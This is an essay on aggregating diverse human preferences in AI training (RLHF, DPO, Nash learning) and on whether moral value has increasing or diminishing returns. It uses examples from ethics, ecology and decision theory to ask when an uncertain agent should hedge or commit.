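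Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda ranking agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every answer, under mild further conditions. It goes wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than about others. In their example, a company trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Mentioning the grants has higher average utility than omitting them, yet the reward model gives it a lower score.

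### A compromise worth 0.05

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators judge four options. Each group has a favourite that the other slightly dislikes, and both groups see a little value in a compromise.

| Option | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Borda points | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's extreme | 1 | −0.01 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0.495 |
| Compromise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.05 |
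| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Group 2's extreme | −0.01 | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0.495 |

The compromise gets the highest fitted score, about 0.53, although either extreme has about ten times the compromise's mean utility. Each extreme scores about 0, and doing nothing scores about −0.53.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Annotators would make the same choices whether the compromise was worth 0.707 to each group, as half the budget is with square-root values, or 0.25, as it is with squared values. The reward model therefore gives a good compromise and a poor one the same score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons, however many it has, can always rank options correctly by average utility.

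Optimising the score lowers people's average utility in this example. RLHF normally penalises a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the best policy with this penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/w), where r is the answer's score and w is the weight of the penalty. A chatbot that starts by choosing among the four options at random gives people an average utility of 0.26. Training with w = 1 lowers this to 0.25. With a weaker penalty of w = 0.1, the chatbot picks the compromise 99 per cent of the time, and average utility falls to about 0.05.

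The compromise wins only because annotators also compared it with doing nothing, which both groups rank lower. Without that option, the other three tie at 2 points each. Including an option that no sensible chatbot would choose can therefore determine which of the others comes first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of sensitivity in opinion surveys. The researchers estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center questions, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. They also extended the Borda result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

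Borda ranking does have one safeguard, which is that b can't come first if everyone prefers a to b. In that case, a beats b and wins at least as often as b against every other option. Partly blocking both mine shafts, which killed every animal, would therefore lose. An even split that misses both groups' minimums would also lose. Each group would be indifferent between that split and the other group's extreme, and the split would win only a third of its comparisons, while either extreme would win two thirds. A compromise benefits from the ranking only if it is at least slightly better than nothing. Convex values easily produce such compromises. With squared values, the even split has a higher Borda count than either extreme, provided that doing nothing is among the options.

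### When annotators waver

These calculations assume that annotators always choose the answer they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, which helps because someone who barely prefers an answer will choose it little more than half the time. We can therefore learn something about how much people like an answer from how often they choose it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person has their own utilities and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, with a number β that sets how reliable the choices are. If one option's utility to a person is higher by d, that person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)).

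With β = 1, the two extremes in the table have the highest Borda counts. The compromise overtakes them only when β reaches about 36. At that value, annotators choose the compromise over doing nothing 86 per cent of the time, although the difference is worth just 0.05 to them. So the bad result requires people to choose consistently even when the difference between the options hardly matters to them. This is plausible, since people can be very consistent about small matters of taste.

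Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained system delivers. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large and there are many options. At β = 5, this means no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best average utility. RLHF without a penalty for departing from the system's original behaviour guarantees at least 16 per cent.

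An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no rival policy would beat in pairwise votes. (Its only connection to the Nash product used in bargaining is that both are named after John Nash.) In the table's example, as long as annotators waver at all, Nash learning picks one of the extremes or tosses a coin between them, which gives a mean of 0.495. If they never waver, the compromise ties with the extremes, and even this method may choose it.

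When RLHF penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this growth comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. This is a good reason not to blame RLHF for the exponential loss, but the loss could still be substantial when β is large. All these guarantees also concern the average user, so they don't show how any particular group fares.

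### Steering into the obstacle

Imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy demonstrations, can fail in a cruder way. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and half the demonstrators steered 30 degrees left while the other half steered 30 degrees right. If a developer trains the robot to minimise its average squared error, it will learn to drive straight into the obstacle. Driving straight is always 30 degrees off, for an average squared error of 900. Always steering left would match half the demonstrations exactly but be 60 degrees off the rest, for an average of 1,800.

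*RoCUS* (2020) describes this failure in a simple navigation controller that got stuck in obstacles in about 10 per cent of its runs. *ABC* (2022) tested it with an agent that started in one corner of a square and had to reach either of two others without touching an obstacle in between. There were 1,000 demonstrations for each destination. Standard imitation did well when trained on demonstrations for only one destination. When trained on both sets, it predicted the mean and earned no meaningful reward, while a method designed to choose one of the demonstrated behaviours succeeded.

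The robot's average is worse than the Borda compromise, since it can be an action that no one demonstrated and everyone would reject. It fails for the same reason as the midpoint between two distant ideals. Averaging utilities instead of actions avoids this bad compromise. If the two groups in the table gave numerical ratings, a model trained on squared error would learn the mean utilities, 0.495 for each extreme and 0.05 for the compromise, and choose an extreme.

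Recent robotics work keeps alternative routes separate. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), an expert program considers every combination of left and right passes around the obstacles, 2ⁿ for n obstacles. A network learns from the best-scoring combination to propose left or right for each obstacle, and an optimiser then works out the movement. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) describes each possible passage separately, with its own suggested action.

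A language model trained to predict text also keeps alternatives separate, because it learns a probability for each possible next word. If half its examples recommend one plan and half recommend another, it can produce either plan in full. The merging happens later, when a single reward score has to represent everyone's judgement of an answer.

Some reward models avoid even that by predicting a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version gives each answer a distribution of utilities, which is wide where hidden context matters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and compares its predictions with repeated human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Such a model can in principle distinguish an answer that everyone rates 2 from one that half the people rate 4 and half rate 0. The developer still has to decide which of the two the chatbot should give.

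*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three possible aims. A chatbot can present several reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism), or vary its answers so that each view appears in proportion to how many people hold it (distributional pluralism). Listing several views works well for a question about ethics, where the reader can choose among them, but is less useful for a robot that has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

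### What experiments have measured

Experiments show that training on pooled preferences can lower average satisfaction and leave some groups worse off. None of the experiments discussed here found an output that every group rated poorly, but most didn't measure anything that could have revealed one.

In an early experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then checked how often each model scored the harmful answer higher in pairs collected from jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

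| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is a fairly good hedge. Tossing a coin between the two specialised models would, on average, score the harmful answer higher in 28 per cent of pairs and give 61 per cent agreement on helpfulness. The pooled model does better on both measures. A cautious rule close to maximin, which judges each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, did better still on safety. With one of the models that predict a range, this rule scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4 per cent of pairs and gave 66.2 per cent agreement on helpfulness.

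Shirali and colleagues describe a case closer to such a compromise, which they call "mediocrity promotion". One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, which have an average reward of 1, although either extreme would average 1.33. The researchers saw the same pattern in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user, whose favourites lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a circular scale. DPO favoured responses near 0, while average reward was highest near −10 and 10. In both cases, though, a third of the users got their favourite.

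Their largest test fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on choices by three artificial types of user who preferred different lengths of text. DPO ranked 67.4 per cent of answer pairs in the same order as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 71.7 per cent. The measure counts correctly ordered pairs, so it can't show how much any type of user lost.

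For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who disagreed about the same answer in 85 per cent of cases. They trained seven models on toxicity ratings and compared five ways of handling the disagreement, including majority vote, averaging and keeping every rating. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority vote did. This is a good reason not to discard minority views, but the comparison doesn't show whether each group liked the result.

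*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared versions of a small Llama model trained on the preferences of different groups of people. A version trained on representative panels averaged a Borda score of 2.33, against 1.84 for one trained on everyone in PRISM, a large international dataset, so choosing annotators carefully evidently matters. But a Borda score can't show whether the winning model was excellent or merely second in most rankings.

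The best evidence on separate groups comes from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person and trained several policies for choosing a coffee. For each of six overlapping groups, they then compared what the group received with the best any single policy could have given it, using ratings from people outside the training set.

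For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, so the group got roughly 78 per cent of what it could have had. Choosing at random gave a ratio of 1.12. The two methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction above the random baseline but lowered it for several groups. A policy that used people's group memberships brought the ratio down to 1.08. The results were similar when a language model played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The ratio was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group-based policy.

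These losses are moderate, partly because of the design. Every policy had to stay fairly close to random choice, and none could serve any one coffee more than about 73 per cent of the time. Serving different coffees at random is also more like choosing between commitments by coin toss than blending them.

The same design could test the worry directly if it included an option that each group ranks just above its rivals' favourites but hardly values, like the compromise worth 0.05. Brodkey and colleagues train on comparisons and evaluate on ratings, so they would see whether a policy that wins the votes is worth almost nothing to every group.

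## Which real values have these shapes?

We assumed squared and threshold values in the earlier examples. To find out whether someone's values have such a shape, we can offer them gambles. Suppose a person can choose between half of some good for certain and an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. If they prefer the gamble, half of the good is worth less than half as much to them as the whole. If they prefer an even chance of either of two amounts to getting the midway amount for certain, whichever two amounts we pick within a range, their value is convex over that range. If they always prefer the certain amount, it is concave.

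The test works because choices between gambles define utility, as they do when Moorhouse and MacAskill compare whole futures. If half a budget is as good as a 30 per cent chance of all of it, then half the budget has 30 per cent of the value of the whole.

Some moral views don't fit this definition. It requires, among other things, that a view can compare any two prospects, and that it treats no outcome as so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish the better prospect, which is the one we should hope for, from the one it would be right to choose, and the test concerns only the first. Someone may think that a gamble with other people's lives is the better prospect and still think it wrong to take the risk on their behalf.

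### Half of what?

In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) says that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even gamble between living to 125 and dying at once. Both options offer 50 more years on average, so the later years must be worth less than the earlier ones. But he also thinks someone due to die in a year might reasonably risk instant death for less than a one-in-twenty chance of twenty more years, because that would be long enough to raise a family. If every year were worth the same, the break-even chance would be about one in twenty. If Chappell is right about both cases, the value of remaining life is S-shaped, with increasing returns over short spans and diminishing returns over long ones.

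The increasing returns here come from the many years it takes to raise a family. The threshold lies in the time needed to produce the good, so the person can still think half a family has some value. By contrast, someone who thinks a promise 90 per cent kept is a broken promise has a threshold in the value itself.

Both kinds of threshold give an agent the same reason not to split a budget, but only a threshold in production can be lowered by a cheaper method or an earlier donor. Neither would make a broken promise any better. According to the notes in Forethought's full edition of the essay, each extra unit of most goods is less useful than the last at familiar scales, while specialisation and trade can give a civilisation increasing returns. Neither fact settles whether each extra unit of what people ultimately care about matters more or less than the last.

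### Rights and wilderness

The clearest candidates for thresholds in value are things that seem impossible to respect only in part. In the trolley case, pushing George onto the track kills him and saves two strangers. Kaczmarek and colleagues add a third option, dangling only George's legs over the track. George survives, and the trolley kills the first stranger but stops before reaching the second. They argue that this violates George's right just as pushing him would, rather than violating part of the right or treating only part of him as a mere means.

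One person dies whether the agent pushes George or dangles his legs, but dangling presumably also maims George. A theory that counts harms therefore ranks dangling below pushing. If the rights theory depends only on whether a violation occurs, it ranks the two equally. So nobody should choose dangling as a compromise, even though George and one stranger survive.

Few people who believe in rights, however, think that maiming someone is as bad as killing him. Suppose that violating George's right has a badness of 1 in itself, that maiming him adds m, and that killing him adds k. An even chance of pushing him or leaving him alone is then better than certainly dangling him if k is less than 1 + 2m. The value therefore has a threshold shape only if the violation itself matters a great deal relative to the harm. Absolutists, who think that no benefit could justify any chance of a violation, have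 no utility function of this kind, but they can still reject the compromise because it is forbidden.

The threshold also applies separately to each person's right at a given time. A government that cannot protect everyone can protect half its citizens, so the number of people whose rights it respects rises steadily with its budget.

Someone may similarly value a forest because nobody has ever altered it, so light logging everywhere would destroy what they care about. They would prefer an even chance of leaving the whole forest alone to the certainty of lightly logging all of it. But clearing half of the forest and never entering the other half would preserve what they value in that half. This value has a threshold in how intensively people use the land, but may have constant or diminishing returns in how much land they leave alone.

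Ecologists face this choice when they compare "land sharing" (farming gently over a large area) with "land sparing" (farming intensively on a small area and leaving the rest wild). Green and colleagues showed in 2005 that the better policy for a species depends on how its numbers fall as farm yields rise. If the first bit of farming does most of the damage, the curve is convex and sparing is better. Phalan and colleagues measured such curves for birds and trees in Ghana and northern India in 2011, and found that more species would do better under sparing than under sharing. This is good evidence of a real convex relationship, though it concerns the numbers of birds and trees, not how much each one matters. Where the curves are convex, a planner who cares about both food and wild species should keep farmland and wild land separate instead of asking every farmer to farm gently.

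### Wholes and their parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this whole was very valuable, but that the object and mere awareness each had little value on their own.

Anyone who accepts Moore's example should prefer an even chance of both parts or neither to an even chance of only the first or only the second, though each gamble offers one part on average. This preference shows only that the parts are complementary, and complementary goods can still have constant returns, as with √(ab). Returns would be increasing if half as much beauty, appreciated half as well, had less than half the value, but Moore's example doesn't establish whether it does.

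Derek Parfit suggested a theory of welfare with the same structure in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that hedonists and people who value knowledge and beauty for their own sake might both be half right, and that pleasure and these other goods might each have little or no value without the other.

Suppose a planner who is unsure between the two theories gives half the population bliss with nothing worth being pleased about, and the other half knowledge and beauty that they don't enjoy. On Parfit's composite view, nobody then has a life worth much. If the planner instead gives everyone some of each, the result may be quite good. The composite view therefore favours compromise within each life but opposes it between lives. Pleasure in something worthless plausibly adds little to a life, but it is less plausible that a joyless discovery adds nothing, so separating the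 two may well lose only part of their value. The view also doesn't imply that a second good life is worth more than the first.

Chappell defends a broader claim, that the value of a moment depends on the rest of the life. A marathon runner's pain may be good for her as part of her effort to test her limits. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. A longer trial added thirty seconds during which the water became slightly less cold. Asked which trial they would repeat, most people chose the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues considered this a mistake, reasoning that more pain can only make an episode worse. Chappell thinks we should believe people when they say that the milder ending improved the whole.

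The experiment doesn't establish either view, because it is hard to tell a considered judgement about the whole from a poor memory of the beginning. If Chappell is right, "half the experience" has no single value, because removing the last thirty seconds makes it worse and removing thirty seconds from the start would presumably make it better. A novel without its final chapters is another example. Some readers would rather have an even chance of the whole book than the first half for certain, and for them the value of that one book has increasing returns. They probably wouldn't prefer an even chance of a whole library to half of it for certain.

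### Species and languages

A species that falls below some minimum number is likely to die out. In 1980, the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep adapting in the long term. The effective size counts breeding animals in an idealised population and is usually well below the actual number. In 2007, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook reviewed thirty years of published estimates and found a median minimum of about 4,200 individuals, with large differences between species.

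A minimum viable population is the number of animals needed for a chosen chance of survival, such as 95 per cent, over a chosen period. The chance of survival rises along a smooth curve as the population grows, so these figures don't mark a sharp threshold. Whether half the minimum viable population gives less than half the chance of survival depends on the shape of that curve.

Small numbers alone don't produce increasing returns. Suppose each animal's line of descendants has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n animals survives is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for ten animals and 88 per cent for twenty. This curve is concave, so hedging does better. If a conservationist can release twenty animals and thinks two species are equally likely to be the one that matters, releasing ten of each gives an expected value of 0.65, while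 releasing twenty of one gives only 0.44.

Returns increase if each animal does better when others are around. Animals in very small populations may fail to find mates or defend themselves, which ecologists call the Allee effect. Suppose a group always survives if it has at least fifteen members and always dies out if it has fewer. Releasing ten of each species then achieves nothing, while releasing twenty of one has an expected value of 0.5. The case for committing to one species therefore depends on its biology at low numbers, and it is strong only when the available resources are close to what one population needs.

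The value of a language also depends on how many people speak it. Five speakers can form 10 pairs and ten speakers can form 45, so at first the opportunities to talk grow much faster than the number of speakers. But no one talks to everybody, so a language probably doesn't become four times as valuable when it grows from one million speakers to two million. In both examples, most of the increasing returns come from reaching the level needed to keep the species or language alive. Survival may be close to all-or-nothing for a single species or language, but a fund that supports fifty of them can scale back to twenty-five.

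### Losses, lives and income

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles, and found that they often take risks to avoid losses. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, 80 per cent preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, but 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people's value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, both measured from a reference point such as what a person has now.

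If that were true of moral value as well, people who think about what they stand to lose would have a reason to commit. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Two groups of participants chose between the same two programmes, which were described differently to each group.

| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
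|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that 600 die | 22% |

The value of saving lives can't be both concave and convex over the same range. If 200 survivors for certain are better than a one-third chance of 600, they are still better when someone describes the same outcome as 400 deaths. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how people choose, but poor evidence for convex moral values. A donor who follows these intuitions might divide a budget between causes when thinking about the people it will save, but give it all to one cause when thinking about the people it won't save. They would do better to count lives the same way each time.

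The evidence on income is much more consistent. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth analysed reports of wellbeing from about 33,000 working adults in the United States and found that it rose roughly with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income came with about the same improvement, so an extra thousand dollars did far more for a poor person than for a rich one. If value is also logarithmic when comparing gambles, a certain income of $40,000 is as good as an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000, even though the gamble averages $50,000.

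A survey scale isn't necessarily a utility function, since a step from 6 to 7 may not matter as much as a step from 2 to 3. But people also buy insurance and avoid large risks to their income, which suggests that the utility of income has diminishing returns. There are exceptions, such as someone who has half the money for an operation and would gamble it to get the rest, which is another threshold in production. For personal goods that people can buy in small amounts, diminishing returns are the sensible default.

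### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, makes a much larger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that human value as a whole collapses if any one of several components is missing. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit the details of human morality.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one "single blow" would be this damaging, not that every omission would. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy,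 boredom and consciousness as qualities where losing any one would remove most of the future's expected value.

One objection is that this is parochial, because alien minds could find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome a civilisation of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures. But people who imagine such a civilisation usually assume that its members are conscious, enjoy varied experiences and choose freely. Those assumptions come from human values, which a machine that only maximises paperclips would not share.

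Another objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would develop it. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then keeps repeating the best option it has found. He considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of our evolution. This seems right, although an agent in a world with much left to discover might keep exploring for a very long time.

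A more serious difficulty is that all his examples remove a component completely, and a small error might do much less harm. Defenders of his view reply that a powerful optimiser can make a small error matter. Besides their theorem about tradeoffs, Cross and colleagues prove two results of this kind. In the first, an agent's value function may differ from the human one in a limited share of a finite number of states. If humans rate no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which humans rate 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If the agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1, it will aim for the crash.

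If humans rate several states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about every one of the perfect states and at least one more. Less demanding values are therefore harder to get catastrophically wrong by accident. The second result assumes that value is continuous and that the agent's ratings rarely differ from humans' by more than a small tolerance. However strict these limits are, some value function meets them and still peaks in a thin spike at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues admit that this function isn't particularly natural.

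None of this shows that value has increasing returns. The second result holds for every continuous human value function with a best and a worst state, including concave ones. Applied to boredom itself, the gamble test even suggests diminishing returns. Going from one experience to a thousand different ones would matter much more than going from a million to two million. If value were proportional to the square root of variety, a future with no variety would be worth nothing, but one with 1 per cent of the ideal variety would achieve 10 per cent of the ideal value. Chappell speculates that indistinguishable moments of experience may count only once, in which case replaying a perfect moment would add nothing.

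Yudkowsky's examples are good reason to think that some components are necessary, and that a hedge that omits one may well be worthless, but they don't count against a hedge that includes a reasonable amount of each.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a related conclusion by classifying moral views. They consider futures in which humanity survives but makes no more effort than today to find and promote the best outcomes, and ask what share of these each view would rate as "mostly great", meaning more than half as good as the best feasible future. They call a view fussy if this share is very small, say below 1 per cent, and easygoing if it is large.

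The test case in "No Easy Eutopia" is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom, with hardly any suffering and with nature restored. The paper argues that most plausible views are too fussy to count even this seemingly near-ideal future as mostly great.

| View of value | Returns to resources | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows faster than resources | Increasing | Fussy | Even more demanding than the next view |
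| Grows in proportion to resources, with no limit | Constant | Fussy | Nearly all resources must go to the best use |
| Has an upper limit for the universe as a whole | Almost constant for anything humanity can do | Fussy | Same as the previous view in practice |
| Has an upper limit for humanity's contribution, counting goods and bads separately | Diminishing for goods | Fussy | A tiny share of bads spoils the result |
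| Has an upper limit for humanity's contribution, counting goods and bads together | Diminishing | Easygoing | Goods can cancel out bads |

On the proportional view, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because humanity could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. A limit on the value of the whole universe changes little, because humanity's share of a vast universe is so small that value would still rise almost linearly across that share.

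The last two rows differ in whether we subtract bads from goods and then limit the result, or limit each separately and then subtract. Suppose that g units of goods are worth g/(1 + g), and that the same formula gives the badness of bads. Ten units of goods with one of bads score 0.9 if we subtract first, but only 0.41 if we apply the limits first. Five units of goods alone score 0.83 either way, so the order of the steps determines which future is better.

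Counting goods and bads separately can make a view extremely strict. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half the possible value of goods, and bads have the same scale. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, a single star system's worth of bads then cancels at least half the possible value. Counting goods and bads together avoids this, but then a tiny change in the balance between enormous amounts of each can turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible too, and add that such a view may favour extinction if the badness of bads has no limit.

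In a footnote, they dismiss the view that value grows faster than resources. Forethought's full edition gives two reasons. The view makes the value of one region depend on what exists elsewhere, and it would accept high risks of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. The first reason can't be decisive, because views that put an upper limit on value have the same feature. The force of the second depends on how steeply value rises. If value grows with the square of resources, 1 per cent more resources would justify an extinction risk of about 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if value is proportional to resources. A civilisation certain of having one galaxy should trade it for a one-in-20-billion chance of having all 20 billion if value is proportional, and for a chance of about one in 4 × 10²⁰ if value is squared. Anyone who finds the first trade fanatical has a strong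 reason to reject squared values at that scale.

### Why a narrow target is different from increasing returns

Fussiness describes how many futures come close to the best one, while convexity describes how value changes as a particular use of resources grows. A view can have either property without the other.

Suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that only 1 per cent of the ways of using them are excellent. An excellent use yields 1 per unit of resources, and any other use yields 0.01. A civilisation that spreads its resources evenly over all possible uses achieves about 0.02, so the target is very narrow. But one that puts half its resources into an excellent use and half into others achieves 0.505. Now suppose an agent is equally unsure between two such views that disagree about which use is excellent. If it gives half its resources to each view's favourite use, it scores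 0.505 under both. If it gives everything to one favourite, it scores 1 under one view and 0.01 under the other, which also averages 0.505, so splitting loses nothing on average.

Suppose that value is the square of the share of resources a civilisation uses well, and that nearly every surviving civilisation uses 95 per cent of them well. Almost every future scores about 0.9, so this view is easygoing. But an agent dividing resources between two hypotheses of this shape should still commit to one of them.

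Fussiness matters for halfway designs and hybrid goods, because they have to score well on two demanding views at once. But an agent can instead divide its resources between the views and meet each view's exact requirements with that view's share.

On one of the fussy views, removing bads does have increasing returns. If bads have a limited total badness, the first bads do the most damage, so removing the last ones brings the most benefit. With the formula used above, ten units of bads have a badness of 0.91. Removing five lowers this only to 0.83, achieving about 8 per cent of the reduction that removing all ten would. An agent unsure which of two things is bad should then clean up one of them completely. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such a limit implausible, because in a world already close to it, a small amount of good would justify adding vast amounts of suffering. If each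 additional bad instead matters as much as the one before, removing bads has constant returns.

### At what scale do minimums matter?

In many of the examples, each unit, such as one person's right, one species or one novel, is nearly all-or-nothing, but the values of separate units add up. To see how much this limits the loss from splitting resources, suppose that an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses that value different kinds of unit. Each unit requires a resource input of 1 and is worth nothing unless it is complete.

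| Budget | Expected number of valuable units from committing | From an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 50 |

The split loses everything when the budget is 1 but only 1 per cent when it is 101, and in the larger case an agent that rounds each share to a whole number of units loses nothing. Real minimums therefore give a small charity a strong reason not to half-fund two projects, but give a government only a weak reason to support just one kind of project.

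For a single life or project, there is good evidence for increasing returns, diminishing returns and complementary goods. For money spent on personal consumption, diminishing returns are by far the best supported. For a civilisation, the serious options are constant returns and an upper limit, and the arguments for narrow targets don't change that.

The exception is a good of which there can be only one, such as the survival of humanity or a treaty that works only if every nuclear power signs it. These goods don't come in smaller copies, so the first row of the table applies even to the richest agent.

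## What can an uncertain agent do when splitting fails?

An agent that cannot usefully split its budget can put everything into one hypothesis, or wait and learn more first. It may also be able to divide its resources differently, so that whatever it gives to a hypothesis is complete enough to be worth something. Each option has drawbacks, and their size depends on the shape of the values.

### Committing to one hypothesis

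With squared values, committing to the more probable hypothesis maximises expected utility. But at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it leaves a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing, which is what people hope to avoid when they hedge. For Armstrong's robot, that chance is 49.9 per cent.

A tiny change in credence also reverses the decision. If the robot's credence in the left square drops from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, it should spend its whole existence in the right square instead. Nobody can estimate a credence in a moral theory to a tenth of a percentage point, so an agent this close to 50 per cent is choosing almost at random. But picking the slightly less probable hypothesis lowers expected value by only 0.002.

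Reversals do more damage when the agent spends its budget in instalments. Suppose it spends ten equal instalments, each on whichever hypothesis is more probable at the time, and its credence in A fluctuates between 0.48 and 0.52. It may well spend five on each hypothesis. It has then split its budget evenly without deciding to hedge, and with squared values that split is worth 0.25.

The agent can prevent this by taking into account what it has already spent. If its credence in A is p and a share s of the budget has gone to A, finishing A is worth p. Giving the rest to B is worth

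p · s² + (1 − p) · (1 − s)²

Switching to B has the higher expected value only if the agent's credence in B is above (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of the budget already spent on A. After spending a tenth of the budget on A, the agent should switch only if its credence in B exceeds 55 per cent, and after spending half, only if it exceeds 75 per cent. The next payment achieves more in a partly finished project than in a new one, so staying with A for this reason isn't the sunk-cost fallacy. With linear values, past payments make no difference, and the agent should switch as soon as B becomes more probable than A.

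An agent that doesn't want a tiny difference in credence to determine which hypothesis gets the whole budget can draw lots instead, which gives each hypothesis a chance at it.

### How much is at stake under each hypothesis?

To choose which hypothesis to commit to, an agent needs a common scale as well as credences. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that changing the scale affects the decision in the same way as changing the credences. Doubling every utility under B is equivalent to doubling B's credence relative to A's. If the trade-off between the hypotheses is straight or bends inwards, the agent goes to an extreme on any scale, and the scale only determines the "tipping point" at which it switches from one extreme to the other.

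When the full budget matters equally under both hypotheses, the agent should commit to whichever one has a credence above one half. When it matters twice as much under B, the agent should commit to B unless its credence in A is above two thirds.

The scale also matters for hedging, but a mistake about it has less drastic effects. Suppose an agent has 60 per cent credence in A and at first thinks the full budget matters equally under A and B, then decides it matters 1.6 times as much under B. A's share drops from 69 to 47 per cent with square-root values, but from 100 per cent to zero with squared values.

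Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which the scale alone determines the choice. An agent with two options divides its credence equally among three utilitarian views. One sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
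| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose first that extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every view. For illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 on the view without limits and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the view that limits only goods. If we treat the near-best future as the best one and dystopia as the worst, the options have these expected values:

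| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on goods and bads | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on goods only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

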